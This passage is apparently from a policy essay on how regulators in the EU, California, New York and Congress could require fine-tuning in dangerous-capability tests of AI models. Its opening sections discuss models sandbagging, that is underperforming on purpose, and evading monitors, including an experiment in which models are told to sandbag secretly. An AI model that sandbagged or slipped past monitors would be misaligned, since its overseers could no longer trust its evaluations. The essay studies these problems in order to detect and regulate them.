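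The regulator may not have to choose, because a basic test for sandbagging needs far less training than a test of what a well-funded attacker could do. In the auditing game, one correct example was enough. Even writing 16 examples for each of ten tests, at two hours per example, would take one expert 320 hours, or eight working weeks. The developer could reuse the examples for later models if it kept them out of those models' training data. Multiple-choice tests might need a few hundred examples, but they already come with correct answers.

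This costs little enough that regulators could require it whenever a low score keeps a leading model in a lower tier. If they suspected sandbagging, they would then require a more thorough test, with more examples, several training runs and reinforcement learning with partial credit. The developer would still have to protect the fine-tuned copy, and some models that aren't sandbagging would gain a few points from learning the answer format. Those points would rarely overstate what people could do with a closed model, since customers can often get the same benefit by putting a few examples in a prompt.

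A regulator could also define suspicion in a way that does not reward developers for failing to look for sandbagging. It could require every developer to repeat OpenAI's experiment, which tells a model to sandbag secretly and measures how often the monitors notice. If they usually miss it, the absence of warning signs is weak evidence that the model is not sandbagging, and the developer would have to run the more thorough test. With the monitor that read only the reasoning, GPT-6 Astra would need that test and GPT-5.6 Sol might not. A model could get caught on purpose, so a low detection rate is stronger evidence that it can evade the monitor than a high rate is that it can't. The result also depends on which monitor is used, since the first layer of the monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice caught almost none of the WMDP sandbagging by either model.

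An outside evaluator would be the best choice to select the training examples. It should draw them from every test of dangerous capabilities, because in the auditing game, training the models on tests where they were already doing their best did not remove the sandbagging on other tests. It could also keep the selection secret until the model is final, which would make it harder for a dishonest developer to prepare a model for particular questions.

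## Legal routes to a fine-tuning requirement in the EU and the United States

An outside evaluator can fine-tune a closed model only if the developer agrees or the law requires it to give access. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations of models with systemic risk but does not mention fine-tuning. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce that article, mainly through the AI Office. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model itself, request changes and impose fines. None of these powers mentions fine-tuning either, so the question is whether the Commission could use any of them to have a particular model fine-tuned and tested.

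Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, so it does not cover every model that an attacker might want to fine-tune. The European Commission presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold it is now reviewing. gpt-oss-120b probably falls below this threshold, because its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. However, the Commission can also designate smaller models. Above the threshold, the obligations apply to open-source models too, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

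### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents a developer has drawn up under Article 55 and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). The AI Office could therefore ask whether a developer fine-tuned its model for each dangerous capability, what data and budget it used, and how the score changed during training.

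Article 91 probably could not be used to make a developer run a test it had skipped, because a result that doesn't exist is hard to describe as information. But the AI Office may evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient. A developer that was about to publish weights and had no fine-tuned results to hand over would give the Office grounds to do so.

The Commission first used this power in late August 2026, but sources disagree about the day. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right, because the requests had already gone out by 26 August. On that day, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen,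 as saying that they had gone out that week, and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported confirmation from a Commission spokesman. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote the following weekend, which may be the source of the later date.

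More than 30 companies received requests, many of them about copyright. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they protect models from theft. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out other such developers because it was already in close contact with them. The access question bears directly on fine-tuning, but none of the published accounts mentions a question about fine-tuning itself.

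The Commission prefers to start more informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. This may be the quickest way to get a fine-tuning test, because an official can simply ask for one before a release. A developer can refuse, but it knows the AI Office could then use its formal powers. But outsiders would probably never learn what the AI Office had asked for, and other developers could not treat the request as a precedent.

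### An evaluation by the AI Office

Article 92 of the EU AI Act is the strongest route to a test of one model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. An alert from the Act's scientific panel is one reason to investigate systemic risk, but the text allows others. A planned open-weight release or clear signs of sandbagging could therefore justify an evaluation even if the provider has supplied all the required documents.

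Random selection would be harder to defend under this article. Each request for access must state its purpose and reasons, and a developer could object that being chosen at random is not a reason to examine its model in particular. The AI Office might answer that it needs some randomly chosen models to measure how often ordinary tests miss dangerous abilities, but no court has considered that argument.

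The article mentions access through APIs, "further appropriate technical means and tools", and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific, stating that the Commission may ask for the weights, internal access, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Developers must not impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

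The regulation's list of types of access does not mention fine-tuning, but the case for allowing it is stronger than the case against. The list is open-ended, access to weights would have little purpose if evaluators could only send prompts, and some employees of any developer can run training. A developer could still argue that a right to access a model is not a right to change it. The list does include access to "inspect and modify the system state", but only during interaction with the model, which sounds more like changing settings than retraining. The Commission's decision must specify the "tools" that the developer has to provide, so it could name the training software and remove much of the doubt.

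The kind of access determines how good a fine-tuning test can be:

| Access | What an evaluator could do | What could still spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Improve prompts and scaffolds | No training is possible |
| Fine-tuning service | Train a copy on chosen examples | Filters may reject dangerous examples, and the service may offer few training methods |
| Copy of the weights | Use any training method | The evaluator needs its own chips, training software and security |
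| Employee-level access | Use the developer's training system and helpful-only versions | The developer controls the computing time and may see the test questions |

Article 2 of the regulation provides for minimum speeds and response times but doesn't say who pays for a training run. Computing for a modest run is affordable, but skilled people may be harder to find. Pisonero Hernández reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that outsiders qualified to assess the most advanced models are even scarcer. He cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If one fine-tuning test occupied three specialists for a month, the AI Office could probably run only a few a year alongside its other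 work.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to help, but those with the most experience of fine-tuning leading models usually got it by working with the developers. The Commission must take into account any contract an expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but applying the rule strictly could exclude many of the people who know how to do the test well.

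Timing is another difficulty. The AI Office can download and test an open-weight model without special access once it is released, but by then it is too late to stop the release. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it should have some warning. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows interim measures, including preventing a model from reaching the market. The Commission would need a preliminary finding that the developer had broken the Act, as well as a risk of serious damage. A plan to publish weights would not be enough by itself, but it might be if the developer's test ignored fine-tuning and the Commission considers such a test too weak for Article 55.

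### Securing the fine-tuned copy

One objection to an official test is that the regulator would be ordering someone to make a more dangerous model. Thieves would have good reason to steal a copy trained to do well on weapons-related biology, and each organisation that holds it gives them another target. The training data may be just as sensitive, because a thief could use it to train other models.

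If the developer is about to publish the weights, the added danger from the test copy is usually brief. After the release, anyone with similar skill, data and money could make a similar copy, so stealing the test copy would mainly save the thief that effort. The risk lasts longer if the test result persuades the developer to keep the model closed, because the copy then has an ability that the public cannot obtain. In that case, the developer should delete the copy as soon as the evaluators have checked their results.

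For a closed model, the best reply to the objection is to train the model inside the developer's own secure systems. The developer already has to protect the original weights and often a helpful-only version, so one more copy there adds less risk than sending weights to an outside laboratory. The objection is a good reason to choose the test's location carefully.

The implementing regulation covers security only in general terms. Before appointing an expert, the European Commission must assess whether the expert has suitable security protocols or access to them, and the expert must maintain them throughout the appointment. The stated aim is to protect business secrets and other confidential information. The Commission could set stricter conditions in its decision on access, such as a ban on moving the copy and a deadline for deleting it.

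The Commission may require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access to a model. This would help keep test questions secret from a developer that might train its model to pass them, but it could also weaken security, because the logs could show who had copied a dangerous model. If the developer's logging is off, the Commission should keep its own record and give the developer's security team a way to investigate a suspected theft without revealing the questions.

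### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a developer for months could avoid several of these problems. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on such "embedded evaluations" in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, defines embedded evaluators as qualified, independent outsiders who have employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

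The word "systems" may matter most for fine-tuning. An evaluator who can use the developer's reinforcement learning software does not have to build a worse copy. The evaluator can also ask the people who trained the model why a run failed, and check whether a helpful-only version is weaker than the release model. METR's outside reviewers of the gpt-oss tests had to rely mainly on written descriptions, transcripts and a short question session.

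On-site access and a company login would not necessarily let an evaluator run training. The Commission's examples of access include internal-only models, training data, monitoring systems, incident records and advance notice of new training methods, but not permission to run training or a guaranteed amount of computing time. The list is only illustrative, so participants could propose both.

The Commission also asks how evaluators could widen the scope of an assessment after it has begun, and who would settle disputes over such changes. This matters for suspected sandbagging, because evidence of it may appear only partway through the assessment. If the agreed scope covers prompting alone, the developer could refuse the training run needed to follow up on that evidence. The workshop will also discuss publication, including when a developer may redact or delay a report. A sensible minimum would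 be to let evaluators disclose that they asked to fine-tune a model and that the developer refused.

Evaluators placed at a company for a long time may come to depend on its goodwill, which can weaken their independence. Cooling-off periods and staff rotation are on the agenda for this reason. Separately, the AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

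The workshop will not create a duty to admit embedded evaluators. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside leading AI companies, which would go further. An Article 92 decision can already require employee-level access for a particular evaluation.

### Requests for measures, and fines

Article 93 looks like the natural basis for ordering a developer to fine-tune, but its wording fits badly. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request:

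- Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. Article 55, with its duty to evaluate models, is missing.
- Measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. By that stage the AI Office may already have run the fine-tuning test itself.
- Restrictions on the model's availability, or its withdrawal or recall.

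The Commission could still use its power to restrict availability to obtain a fine-tuning test indirectly. It could ask a developer to hold back the weights and say that it would reconsider after seeing fine-tuned results. It would have to show that the restriction was necessary and appropriate, and the developer would probably object that the Commission was using a market restriction to order an experiment.

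Developers can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make these binding. A company could promise to fine-tune every model before publishing its weights. The article refers to commitments to implement "mitigation measures", so the promise would be legally safer if the company also agreed not to publish a model that crossed a defined threshold. Christoph compares the procedure to the way companies settle investigations under EU competition law, and thinks it could be powerful if the AI Office uses it early.

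The missing reference to Article 55 matters less for fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the relevant provisions of the Act. The same maximum applies to developers that ignore an information request, refuse access for an evaluation or fail to carry out a requested measure. (Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for withholding information or access, but the official text does not contain one.)

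The Commission could therefore fine a developer for an evaluation that falls short of the state of the art without first ordering a better one. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, hundreds of times the likely computing cost of a modest fine-tuning test. Even a small chance of such a fine could change a developer's behaviour.

The Commission would find it difficult to win the case. It would have to show at least negligence, and a developer that had signed the Code would point out that the Code mentions fine-tuning only as an example. The developer would have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing, and the EU's Court of Justice could cancel or reduce the fine. The easiest case to win would involve an open-weight model that outsiders had quickly fine-tuned past a threshold its developer said it had not reached. Other developers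 would learn from a decision in such a case what the Act requires, but only after the harm had become possible.

### Developers that have not signed the Code

A developer outside the Code does not have to follow Appendix 3.2, but it must still comply with Article 55. It may therefore have more freedom to choose a method but have to do more to defend its choice. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines say that developers outside the Code can expect more information requests and will have to provide more detail.

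Some of the main publishers of open weights have not signed the Code. Meta, for example, had still not signed in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). To require fine-tuning from such a company, the AI Office would have to rely on the phrase "state of the art" in the Act. It could cite the gpt-oss tests as evidence that fine-tuning before an open release is feasible. The company could reply that such testing is not yet an accepted standard, because only one leading developer is known to have published it.

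When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account a developer's commitments under a code of practice. A signatory that fine-tuned its model and still missed a dangerous ability would be in a better position than a company that had made no commitments and had not fine-tuned its model.

### A revised Code, guidance and standards

The EU could also change the general rules instead of pursuing individual models. A revised Code could replace "such as" with a clear duty to fine-tune any model with a credible misuse scenario before publishing its weights. But signing would remain voluntary, so a company that disliked the duty could leave.

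Issuing guidelines would be quicker than revising the whole Code, since the AI Office could simply explain how it interprets the existing text. However, guidelines can only clarify existing duties, not create new ones. A guideline that open-weight developers must consider what attackers could train their models to do would clearly count as clarification, but one that set a fixed training budget for every developer might create a new duty.

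Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would carry more weight because a developer that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. But standards take a long time to develop. Christoph explains that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems and tied the new timing to whether standards and other support were ready. A standard for fine-tuning in dangerous-capability tests would also have to deal with much less settled science.

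One objection to writing a method into law is that it will go out of date. Martino Lena argues that fixed safety standards may be the wrong target because the technology changes so fast. The Commission is already reviewing the Act's 10²⁵ threshold, which is some evidence for this view. A rule written in 2024 that required supervised fine-tuning on a set number of examples would have missed the benefit of reinforcement learning, and a developer might have spent its time complying with the rule instead of running a better test.

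Regulators could answer this objection by setting the required result in the rule and leaving the method to guidance. The rule could require developers to estimate what a defined attacker could make the model do by changing its weights. Guidance could explain how to do this with current methods, and the AI Office could revise it every year. A developer could use another method if it showed, on a comparable model, that the method drew out at least as much ability as the recommended one. The objection is persuasive against a fixed procedure, but less so against naming fine-tuning as the default for open weights, because attackers will still be able to alter a model they have downloaded, whatever methods they use in the future.

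Martino Lena would rather have the next Code make developers disclose their judgement calls, such as when they decided to stop testing, using a public list that the AI Office maintains. Disclosure would stay useful longer than a required method and would let the AI Office compare companies. Disclosure alone would not make developers run a test, so it seems more useful alongside a testing duty for open-weight releases than in place of one.

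### California's SB 1047

California came closer than the EU to requiring developers to account for later modification when they test a model. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, it would have required developers to write a safety protocol describing how they would test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The protocol would also have had to address the possibility that someone could use the model, or a derivative of it, to make post-training modifications or create another large model in a way that could lead to such harm.

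The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* clearly counted fine-tuning as a modification. A California State Assembly analysis of one version of the bill defines post-training modification as changing a model's capabilities "by any means, including, but not limited to, fine-tuning". The bill also treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about ten times the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b, and would cost roughly $42 million at $2 an hour for each chip. An attacker with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined would have stayed far below the limit, so the original developer would have had to consider that attacker's copy in its protocol.

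Even so, the bill did not require developers to fine-tune anything. A developer could have addressed modification by citing experiments on other models, or by arguing that its model was too weak for fine-tuning to matter. The state's attorney general could have challenged a poor explanation, since the bill gave that office access to the full protocol. But the largest fines listed in thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* applied after harm had occurred. They were 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

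An earlier draft from the California Legislature was stricter. It would have required a developer to determine, before training began, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, allowing for a reasonable safety margin and for post-training modifications. This requirement resembles the case for fine-tuning a model near a threshold, but the developer would not yet have had a model to fine-tune. It would have had to estimate the effect of fine-tuning from its earlier models.

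The California Legislature's *SB 1047* also addresses both objections. A late version excluded use for training or "reasonable evaluation" from its prohibition on using risky models, so making a test copy would not have broken the prohibition. To keep the law current, a state body would have set new computing thresholds from 2027. Developers would also have had to consider guidance from federal standards and AI safety bodies, which could update it without a new law.

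### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and relies much more on disclosure. Developers with revenues above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must describe their risk assessments and say whether third parties took part and whether the model reached any of the developer's risk thresholds, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Smaller developers that train models above the law's computing threshold must publish a shorter summary.

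California's SB 53 does not require developers to fine-tune, but it could make a voluntary promise to do so enforceable. If a company's published framework says that it will fine-tune a model before releasing the weights, the company has to do it. OpenAI's clearest statement about such fine-tuning is in its Preparedness Framework, but a promise is much easier to enforce if it appears in the company's separate SB 53 document. The law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep that document vague.

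The transparency report doesn't have to include much about elicitation either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes summaries of the assessments, their results and the role of third-party evaluators. A developer could write these summaries without mentioning whether it had tested a fine-tuned copy of the model.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe how they test whether someone could modify a model in a way that increases the risk of critical harm. That wording could have supported a fine-tuning requirement, at least for open-weight models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

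### Federal guidance and the bills before Congress

Federal guidance can go into more technical detail, but developers do not have to follow it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary draft guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful AI models in 2024 and revised them in January 2025. State law can give such guidance a little more force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they approach national and international standards and industry best practices. If a NIST standard recommended fine-tuning before open release, a large developer would have to say how it approached that standard but could still decide not to fine-tune.

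Congress could go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The regulator could choose to use fine-tuning tests under any of the three, but the proposals differ in how much pressure they would put on a developer.

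Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a fine-tuning test would have to come from the regulator's own evaluations or from a developer that wants to avoid having its model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is the best fit for open weights, because the regulator could withhold approval until it had seen what a fine-tuned copy could do. To make its decisions predictable, the regulator would need to publish in advance the budget it assumes an attacker has and the level of concern.

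The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Like the EU's embedded evaluators, they could fine-tune a model only if their access included training systems and computing time. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would give companies a financial reason to look for sandbagging, but less reason to test what a criminal could do by retraining a downloaded model. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

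None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. California or New York could therefore require fine-tuning in capability tests before open-weight releases without waiting for Congress, and they could take much of the wording from SB 1047's definitions.
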